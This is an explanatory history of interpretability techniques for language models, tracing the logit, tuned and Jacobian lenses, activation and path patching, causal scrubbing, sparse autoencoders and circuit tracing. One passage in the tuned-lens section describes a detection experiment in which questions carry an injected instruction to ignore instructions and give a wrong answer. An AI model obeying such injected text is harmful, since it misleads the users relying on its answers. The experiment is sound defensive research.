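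### Reading GPT-2 at every layer

The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix W has a row of 1,600 numbers for every token, and its unembedding matrix is Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the final activation by Wᵀ gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

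nostalgebraist did the same multiplication with the activation h after every earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = norm(h_ℓ) Wᵀ

Here "norm" rescales the activation to a standard mean and length. GPT-2 never computes these intermediate scores, and its training did not require them to make sense.

When GPT-2 processed a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the logit lens's top-scoring token in the earliest layers was either nonsense or a crude guess, such as a word of the right part of speech. The guesses improved with depth, and by the middle layers GPT-2's eventual choice usually ranked high among the 50,257 tokens. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers switched to the correct "oregressive". The final guess was sometimes wrong, as after "model with 175", where the top token changed from "million" to a comma, though the abstract has "billion".

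nostalgebraist also tried a text that GPT-2 could complete by copying. It has a sentence about what people sometimes mean by "plasma", followed by "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the words "when people say" occur twice and a simple rule of continuing any repetition would have given the answer. The lens showed at which depth the word appeared, but not how GPT-2 had retrieved it. Sixteen months later Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism for this kind of copying, the induction head.

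The input tokens also seemed to vanish. To compare layers, nostalgebraist used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two probability distributions match and large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. By this measure, the decoded distribution was already more like the final output than like the input after a single layer. nostalgebraist had expected it to shift gradually from one to the other across the layers.

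A reader objected that this divergence is not a distance, since KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) can differ greatly. When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead of the output, the jump after the first layer was much smaller but still present. Input tokens often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257, and the first "plasma" stayed strikingly visible. Perhaps GPT-2 preserves rare tokens for later copying, but "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this pattern. The original claim that GPT-2 discards its inputs was therefore too strong, and nostalgebraist added the new measurements to the post.

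### Why intermediate layers are readable at all

A network could do the same computation as GPT-2 and still be unreadable through the lens. If every layer first rotated the vector arbitrarily, no information would be lost, but multiplying by Wᵀ would give gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why this does not happen.

Residual connections and weight decay together lead training to favour many small steps in a shared set of coordinates. With residual connections, each layer only adds to the stream, so a coordinate keeps its meaning from layer to layer unless training changes it. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights during training. If a change of size 1 takes a weight of size 1, making it in one layer gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while spreading it evenly over ten layers gives 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

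The post tested neither reason, and neither explains the jump at the first layer. One commenter thought the jump was unsurprising, because a token's embedding depends only on that token, while the first layer adds information from all the tokens before it.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University, rejects a later, stronger argument that the lens is valid because the residual stream is linear. According to the note, layers add their outputs to the stream, but this is a weaker property than linearity. Treating changes as additive does work in some cases, according to the note, perhaps because of which functions are easy to learn with residual connections. If so, the lens depends on what a model learns in training, and it may work on one model but fail on another with the same architecture.

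### Who else was close?

The post cites a precedent, Universal Transformers, a 2018 design that applies the same layer repeatedly to refine a guess. The idea of refinement had appeared earlier in research on image classifiers with residual connections. In 2016, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber argued that such networks learn to improve an estimate step by step, and Veit and colleagues showed that the networks still work with a layer deleted. Jastrzębski and colleagues found in 2017 that each layer tends to move the activation in a direction that lowers the loss.

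Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the last two experiments on a language model, Pythia 6.9B. Each layer's update pointed towards lower loss at least 95 per cent of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosines no larger than 0.05, but much stronger than between random vectors of that size. Deleting any one layer barely affected the model's predictions, except for the first layer, which was crucial. This fits the jump nostalgebraist had seen there.

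Engineers, meanwhile, wanted to take predictions from the middle of a network to save time. If the answer is already clear halfway through, the network can skip the remaining layers. DeeBERT, published in April 2020, applied this idea, called early exit, to BERT. But early-exit methods train the network to produce answers at several depths, so researchers cannot use them to study a model without changing it. Alain and Bengio's 2016 probes left the network unchanged but required training a new classifier at every layer, whereas nostalgebraist's logit lens required no training.

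A commenter on nostalgebraist's post later pointed out a paper that had come out a few months before it, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, and judged its technique essentially the same as the logit lens. In December 2020, four months after the post, Mor Geva and colleagues multiplied a transformer's weights by its output matrix to see which words the weights promoted. Geva's group could have read the post, but the BERT paper came out too early to draw on it, and nostalgebraist evidently did not know of the BERT paper.

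This is good evidence of independent discovery. The lens also requires only a model with public weights and one matrix multiplication, so somebody else would probably have applied it to GPT-style models within a year or so. nostalgebraist probably contributed more to the method's adoption than to its discovery. The post gave it a memorable name, clear pictures and a notebook that anyone could run, and the same commenter guessed that academics cite the post more than any other on LessWrong.

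### Before transformer circuits

*Zoom In* appeared five months before the logit lens post, early enough to have influenced nostalgebraist. But the circuits articles of 2020 were about vision models, and the post doesn't mention them. According to nostalgebraist, other work on the insides of transformers had mostly looked at attention.

The programme did come up in the comments, where a reader recommended a way of factorising matrices and mentioned that OpenAI's Clarity team, Olah's group, usually used it. nostalgebraist guessed in reply that GPT-2 uses far more than 1,600 directions by making them nearly perpendicular, and asked whether there were standard techniques for studying this. *Zoom In* had discussed much the same idea under the name "superposition", so the question suggests that nostalgebraist did not know the programme's work well.

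Any influence in the other direction would have come later. Elhage and colleagues published their account of transformers in December 2021 and said they had developed it over the previous year, so their work began after the post. Their related work section credits nostalgebraist with exploring "the same linear structure of the residual stream we heavily exploit". They say they made a similar observation and then decided that the residual stream is not the basic thing to study, because it is only a sum of what the layers have added.

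The toy model of the superb soup shows the difference. Its score for "happy" is the sum of the first two coordinates, and its score for "sad" is twice the third.

| Step | What it adds to the stream | Change in "happy" | Change in "sad" | Totals the logit lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 2) | +1 | +4 | 1 and 4 |
| First layer | (1, 1, 0) | +2 | 0 | 3 and 4 |
| Second layer | (0, 2, −1) | +2 | −2 | 5 and 2 |

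The logit lens gives the running totals in the last column. Elhage and colleagues studied the separate changes that add up to those totals, and traced them back through the weights to particular attention heads and input tokens.

In the programme's first paper on transformers, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the logit lens as earlier work by an outsider. They do not say that they got the idea from it, and they describe most of their mathematical observations as implicit in earlier work, so the post may have helped them or only anticipated them.

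### Where the lens fails, and the tuned lens

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models and found that it extracted little from EleutherAI's open GPT-Neo models. Keeping the model's last layer in place before the unembedding matrix helped only partly. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before layer 21. With BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top-scoring token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens therefore does not show inputs disappearing early in all transformers.

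The lens can also mislead when its output looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text, and compared these averages with the model's own. For most layers of GPT-Neo, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they considered differed by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the decoded guess from one layer to the next may therefore come from a systematic bias in the lens rather than from the model's computation.

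One source of error is what the lens leaves out. If F stands for what each later layer adds, the model's real output is

norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_ℓ₊₁ + …) W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets all the F terms to zero. That is a poor substitute if the later layers always add some large constant that the model relies on. The coordinates also drift, because a few dimensions with very large values appear at some layers and not at others, and the way activations vary changes gradually with depth.

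The tuned lens corrects for both by giving each layer a matrix A and a vector b:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens_ℓ(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The vector b can represent the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues started with A as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, then trained A and b for 250 steps to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Training A and b for every layer of a model took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

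The tuned lens is a probe, and Belrose and colleagues designed it with the known problems of probes in mind. It is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the correct next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model has missed. It also reuses the model's unembedding matrix, so for GPT-2 it learns a matrix of about 2.6 million numbers per layer instead of a new unembedding matrix of about 80 million.

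Across all the models Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did, and with much less bias. It also seems to rely on features that the model uses. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they looked for the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 and removed each one from the model's activations. The directions with the largest effect on the lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

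The tuned lens's practical value was less clear. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions with an added message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They then tried to detect the message from how the decoded predictions changed across layers. Detection with the tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks, and better than with the logit lens on most. But a simpler method, which measured how far a middle-layer activation lay from normal ones, was perfect on the same five tasks, better than the tuned lens on two of the others, and worse on one.

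Din and colleagues published a similar method at the same time, so the tuned lens was probably a double discovery as well. Both teams could build on nostalgebraist's post, and Belrose and colleagues thank nostalgebraist for discussions. Belrose and colleagues also drew on the reverse-engineering programme. They cite *Zoom In* and Redwood Research's causal scrubbing for the principle that an interpretation should predict the effect of an intervention, and one of their tests swaps activations as causal scrubbing does. The programme helped them check the tuned lens, which itself came from nostalgebraist's method and from probing.

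### Reading weights as words

The unembedding matrix can decode weights as well as activations. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers has an output vector v, and when the neuron fires with strength a, it adds av to the residual stream. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely, without running the model on any text.

Geva and colleagues introduced this reading of feed-forward layers in December 2020. In 2022 Geva and others, including Yoav Goldberg, who had worked on INLP, described these layers as building predictions by promoting concepts in the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues, including Geva, extended the approach to other weight matrices the same year. The top tokens often form recognisable groups, such as prepositions or countries. Belrose and colleagues note that researchers have used such readings to edit models, for example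 to make toxic language less likely.

Researchers in this line of work came largely from academic language research, but the circuits researchers read weights in the same way. For each attention head in a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the embedding matrix, the head's weights and the unembedding matrix. The product is a table of about 2.5 billion numbers, each giving the effect of attending to one token on the score of one possible next token. From these tables, they found that 10 of the model's 12 heads mainly copied tokens from earlier in the text.

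The table also explained some of the model's odd mistakes. The model stores where a head attends separately from which tokens the head then makes more likely. A head that makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must therefore do the same for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

In a model with one attention layer, this reading is almost exact because no later layer can change what a head has written. In a deep model, it has the same weakness as the logit lens, since a neuron in an early layer may promote a word directly while also causing changes in later layers that matter more. Elhage and colleagues also found that in larger models, the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The model can use the rest to store information that is nearly invisible in vocabulary space.

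### Letting the model describe its own activations

All these methods give a list of single tokens, but Patchscopes, a framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, can give whole phrases, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) explain in *Lenses*. A researcher takes an activation from one run of a model, for example the layer-4 activation for "UK", and substitutes it for a word in a second prompt that invites a description. The model then continues the second prompt, and in this example its answer shows that layer 4 already represents the UK as a country.

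Patchscopes needs no training, and its inventors drew on both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Goswami and Bompilwar point out that when the description makes no sense, the cause could be the original activation, the model that reads it or the wording of the second prompt.

A related method, the Diffusion Lens of Toker and colleagues, takes intermediate activations from the part of an image generator that processes the prompt and passes them to the part that generates the picture. A common animal such as a kangaroo was recognisable in pictures from early layers, but a dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared only in those from later layers.

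### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had published the first work on transformer circuits, returned to the logit lens in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), whose results the company announced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is working with and could put into words, even if it is not about to. They found that a small set of these concepts is available for many kinds of reasoning, and compared this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

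Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here describes how a tiny change in the activation at layer ℓ would change the final activation. It varies from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts and over all pairs of a position t and the same or a later position t′:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then decode an activation as softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. At a single position, the final activation is h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, so its derivative with respect to h_ℓ is the identity plus the derivative of what those layers add. The logit lens omits this second term.

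The three lenses gave quite different results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. One question had the answer "red", but reaching it required first identifying the subject as Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only meaningless fragments in the first half of the network, but "Mars" and "red" appeared in the later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through.

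Gurnee and colleagues then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps and separately measured how closely each lens matched the model's next-token predictions.

| Lens | What it does to h before unembedding | How researchers get the map | Rank at finding intermediate concepts | Rank at matching the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | No map needed | 2 | 2 at most layers |
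| Tuned | Ah + b | Training it to match the output | 3 | 1 |
| Jacobian | Jh | Averaging derivatives | 1 | 3 at most layers |

The rankings are almost opposite because training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the answer early. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding how soon the answer becomes predictable, but it is a poor guide to what the model represents along the way. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b alone. Because b is the same for every input, that advantage contains no information about the text.

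*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, uses a sentence about Michael Jordan to explain how the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ. When a model reads the name, it retrieves facts such as "basketball", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The tuned lens is a fitted map, so it captures whatever usually follows from an activation, including conclusions that later layers have yet to reach. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of a slight change to the activation, too small to set off much further computation. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later words, and the reviewer attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to this.

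Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the concepts the lens shows. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. They then replaced the component of the activations along the "soccer" direction with an equal one along the "rugby" direction, and the model answered "rugby". In multi-step problems, removing a concept's direction found with the Jacobian lens changed the output about twice as much as removing one found with either of the other two lenses.

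The lens captures only a small part of what the activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each of many concepts from the model's activations, and split it into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but it greatly affected what the model could report. When the researchers tried to replace one concept with another, swapping only the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder. The lens also reveals little in the first third of the network, and it can identify only concepts with single-token names.

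The reviewer reproduced the main results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the case for the new lens persuasive. The logit lens is still useful because it takes almost no compute to run and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. The new lens needs many backward passes through the model to compute its Jacobians, although ten short texts were enough for it to beat both older lenses.

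Gurnee and colleagues credit the logit lens for their premise and the tuned lens for the idea of a separate map for each layer. Their averaged Jacobian resembles one that Hernandez and colleagues had used to study how models recall facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. Gurnee and colleagues also trace the practice of treating parts of a transformer as linear to Elhage and colleagues. The reverse-engineering programme therefore contributed to this refinement, both through its earlier research and through the laboratory that employed Gurnee's team.

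The method needs only a model's weights and some ordinary text, not a circuit. The reviewer classes it as a way to find a model's variables rather than its algorithms. It can show that the model represents Mars, and swapping directions can show that the answer depends on Mars, but neither explains how the earlier layers got from the question to Mars.

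## 2020–2025: Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

To find out how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to follow effects from one part of the network to the next. They mostly do this with activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. These tools serve the aim of the reverse-engineering programme most directly, so if any tool could not have existed without the programme, it should be one of these.

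### Swapping activations between runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates activation patching with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network first adds x and y and stores the sum at a location L₁.

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at L₁. If the researcher is right, it represents 9.
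2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but put the saved activation in place of the one at L₁.
4. Compare the two outputs.

If L₁ holds x + y and the network uses it, the new output is 9 + 3 = 12. If L₁ holds only x, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If later layers ignore L₁, the output is still 6. A probe could not rule out that later layers ignore L₁.

Two groups published experiments using this kind of swap in April 2020. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a way to separate the drug's direct effect from the effect that passes through the aspirin. Vig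 and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin, between a model's input and its output. They could observe the same model both with and without an intervention, while doctors can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured how much of this change passes through one neuron by keeping the word "nurse" but setting the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They measured the rest by changing the word to "man" and holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". They also patched attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144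 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

Vig and colleagues wanted to find where language models carry gender bias and were dissatisfied with probes because they show only correlation. Their review of earlier work covers probing, saliency, causal inference and fairness, but not circuits.

The other group, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), asked in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* whether BERT had learned a particular algorithm. "Dance" implies "move", and negation reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance". When two sentences differ by one word, a simple program can judge whether one implies the other by working out how the two words are related, then reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not". The group looked for a place where BERT stores the relation between the words. Linear probes could read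 it at 34 of the 36 locations considered, so probing did little to narrow the search.

They then chose the most promising location and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. If BERT follows the program, a swap should reverse its answer exactly when the word relations in the two examples differ. This held without exception within four groups of examples, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678. If the swaps had affected the output at random, a group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. The result is good evidence that BERT follows the program on some inputs, but it leaves most of the examples unexplained.

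Geiger had arrived at the technique independently, though his team cited Vig and colleagues' paper when they published. In 2021 he and his colleagues generalised the technique into a method they called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a location in the network, and makes the same swap in both. The algorithm explains the network to the extent that the outputs agree. On a difficult test with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", a classifier built on BERT scored 88 per cent and partly matched the expected algorithm, while a recurrent network scored 46 per cent and did not match it. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the method was clearly limited because researchers had to work out which matches to test, and could miss an algorithm by testing the wrong ones.

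So activation patching did not originate in circuits research. Two groups invented it, and one had no interest in algorithms. The other, Geiger's group, wanted to recover an algorithm, but took its ideas from linguistics, cognitive science and the theory of causation. This circuit-level ambition helped produce interchange interventions, as the group called these swaps, but it wasn't exclusive to Olah's programme. Hupkes and colleagues had pursued a similar aim with probes in 2017.

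### Following a path through GPT-2

Reverse-engineers wanted to know how a model's components work together, as well as which ones are important. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of cases.

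Wang and colleagues introduced path patching because ordinary patching cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that only influences another head. Path patching lets the changed activation reach only chosen components. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, and worked backwards from the output.

The researchers first patched the direct path from each head to the output. The three heads that contributed most to the right answer, called "name mover" heads, attend to Mary and copy the name. To check the copying, they used the unembedding matrix to decode what each of these heads would write if it attended to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

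Next they patched the paths into the part of each name mover that determines where it attends. This revealed four heads that stop the name movers from attending to "John". Those four depend on other heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. Together, the heads in effect list the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes, some of them surprising. "Backup" name movers take over the copying only when the researchers disable the regular ones, and a few heads make the correct answer less likely. The circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model cannot do the task with only the first of them active.

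Wang and colleagues presented path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), and noted that the result is equivalent to a "path-specific effect", which Pearl had already defined. The mathematics therefore already existed outside the reverse-engineering programme, but researchers traced chains of heads back from the output to answer the programme's own question. Ranking the heads is enough for someone who only wants to locate gender bias. In 2024, *The Same But Different*, a study of how models process different languages, described path patching as the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability.

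### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a single procedure for testing a proposed circuit, meant to replace the improvised checks of earlier work. The researcher states which parts of the network compute which quantities. The algorithm then makes every kind of activation swap that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged if the statement is correct, and measures how much performance falls.

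In the network that adds three numbers, suppose the hypothesis is that L₁ holds x + y. Replacing the activation at L₁ for the input (1, 2, 3) with the one for (0, 3, 8) should then leave the output at 6, because 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 are equal. Parts of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. The algorithm starts at the output and works back to the inputs, repeating this for every quantity. Redwood Research preferred random inputs to the common practice of setting an activation to zero or its average, because zero or the average may be unlike anything the rest of the network normally receives.

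Geiger's method would instead insert the activation for 4 + 5 and check that the output becomes 12. Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should change nothing. The uninformative hypothesis that every detail of every part of the network matters therefore always passes, because it allows no swaps. But causal scrubbing can treat each path through the network separately, so it can test more specific claims about which component uses which information.

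When a reader pointed out that causal scrubbing resembled Geiger's work, one of the Redwood developers replied that the team had known that work well, considered causal scrubbing importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. Someone reading only the citation list would have thought the team had reinvented the idea without knowing of Geiger's work.

Theoretical work has since brought the methods back together. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), from Geiger's group, describes activation patching, path patching, causal scrubbing and steering in one mathematical language, and the journal version, Geiger (2025), also lists concept erasure and sparse autoencoders. *The quest for the right mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) retells the field's history in terms of causal mediation, grouping studies by the kind of component they intervene on. A common framework shows how the methods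 are related mathematically, but it isn't evidence that one came from another.

### Sparse autoencoders and their ancestors

Patching requires a researcher to choose what to swap. Whole heads and layers are coarse, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to provide better parts. An SAE turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

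h = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W_D is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding number in h gives the amount of that direction in x. Training adjusts the matrices W_E and W_D and the vectors b_E and b_D to minimise

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many directions or large amounts of them. The number λ sets the balance. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns at one, since training could otherwise evade the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the columns.

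Neuroscientists had developed the principle to explain vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of natural photographs. The patterns they found looked like short edges at various positions and angles, much like the edges that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The method became known as sparse coding.

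Language researchers applied the same principle to word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) noted that word vectors look nothing like the representations in most linguistic theories, which sort words into classes. Citing later work by Olshausen and Field, they converted the vectors into longer ones made up mostly of zeros. They then tested whether people could pick out the word that did not belong in a group, and found the new dimensions easier to interpret than the original ones.

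Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match), is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They called this "linear superposition" and showed that sparse coding can recover the senses. About 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms, were enough to describe the senses of the whole vocabulary. Goh's post on the thought vector, from the same year, applied similar mathematics to images.

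These researchers used iterative algorithms to find their directions. *SPINE* (2017) instead used a sparse autoencoder, also on word vectors, with the explicit goal of making them interpretable. Its loss has one term for reconstruction and two for sparsity. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), which applied the method to medical vocabulary, traces the sparse autoencoder to teaching material by the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

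The last step before the programme's own work was to move from word vectors to a transformer's activations. Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, did this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They argued that if word vectors are sparse sums of elementary meanings, a transformer's activations should be too. They learned a single dictionary of directions, which they called "transformer factors", for activations from several layers, and interpreted each direction by looking at the texts in which it was most active. By March 2021, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on language representations and applied sparse coding to a transformer, without needing to identify a circuit for either.

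### What the theory of superposition added

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic's team built small networks in which they could observe superposition, which *Zoom In* had only hypothesized. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

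A simplified calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose all five directions have length one, and a feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the activation. If one feature is present with strength 1, its reading is 1, while its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the right feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, each has a reading of 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The same steps then leave only the absent feature. Superposition is therefore useful to a network only if such collisions are rare.

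The pentagon also shows how an SAE's penalty works. Suppose an activation equals one of the five directions. An SAE can rebuild it exactly from that direction with strength 1, which adds 1 to the penalty term before multiplying by λ. It can also use the directions on either side, but it needs 1.62 of each, which adds 3.24. The penalty therefore favours the simpler description, but it does not guarantee a unique one. Using half of a direction and half of an identical copy adds the same amount to the penalty as using the whole direction, so an SAE may split one feature into several.

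Two teams soon applied this to language models. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted a preliminary report in December 2022, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues followed it in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham's team trained SAEs on the residual streams of small Pythia models. Using the sentences about Mary and John again, they showed that patching SAE features located the causes of the model's answer more precisely than patching directions found by other methods. A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

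Both teams were trying to solve the problem that Anthropic's team had described in 2022, so this apparent double discovery is weak evidence that SAEs would have reached language models without the programme. Yun and colleagues provide better evidence, since they had already done something very similar for other reasons. The programme contributed a theory of why networks need more directions than dimensions, a reason to spend far more computation on finding those directions, and a plan to use them as the parts of circuits. It probably brought large SAEs forward by some years, but it did not originate sparse decomposition.

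In May 2024 Anthropic's team showed that SAEs also work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. To steer the model, they set a feature's strength hᵢ to a chosen value c:

x ← x + (c − hᵢ)dᵢ

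Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a column of W_D. When researchers at Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. The company let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude, for a day.

The edit adds a vector, as the smile vector edit did in 2016, but the direction came from an SAE instead of labelled examples. Goh had already edited faces with directions found that way. The demonstration extended an old experiment to a language model and made it famous. A user who already knows which concept to steer can average labelled examples instead, and tests in 2025 compared SAEs with simple methods of that kind. An SAE is most useful when nobody knows in advance which directions to look for.

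### Induction heads under test

Researchers first traced circuits, such as induction heads, by hand. In the simplest version of Elhage and colleagues' explanation of induction heads, when a model reads "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a head in the first layer labels "athan" to record that "N" came before it. At the second "N", a head in a later layer searches for that label and copies "athan". Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly during training, just when models become much better at using earlier parts of a text.

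Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of the behaviour this explanation captures in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each. They kept only the paths the explanation requires and fed unrelated text through all the other paths into the induction heads. On their scale, 0 per cent means the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100 per cent means the loss on every token stays the same. The simple explanation scored 28 per cent.

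They then noticed that several first-layer heads partly attend to the token at their own position. These heads pass on a second copy of the token's identity, which the induction heads could be using. Adding these paths and making some related changes raised the score to 49 per cent. The explanation of the programme's best-known circuit was therefore incomplete even for a tiny model. The researchers could discover this only because the explanation specified which paths should matter.

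### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Tracing a circuit by hand takes months, and attention heads and neurons often have several functions. SAE features are easier to interpret, but a feature in one layer influences features in the next through a nonlinear feed-forward layer, so its effect depends on what else is active.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of a feed-forward layer and tries to reproduce that layer's output:

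L = ‖MLP(x) − x′‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

where MLP(x) is the layer's real output and x′ the transcoder's. The transcoder is therefore a sparse substitute for a step of the computation. This makes it possible to calculate what one feature contributes to another. Suppose a feature is active with strength 2 and adds twice the vector (1, 0, 1) to the residual stream. If a later feature reads the stream with the weights (0.5, 1, 1), the contribution is 2 × (0.5 + 0 + 1) = 3.

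In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a transcoder whose features read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on a single prompt.

1. Run the model on the prompt, with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers.
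2. Keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, so that the substitute gives exactly the original answer.
3. Calculate the contribution of every active feature to every later one and to the output.
4. Remove the unimportant features and group those with similar meanings.
5. Change the corresponding features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

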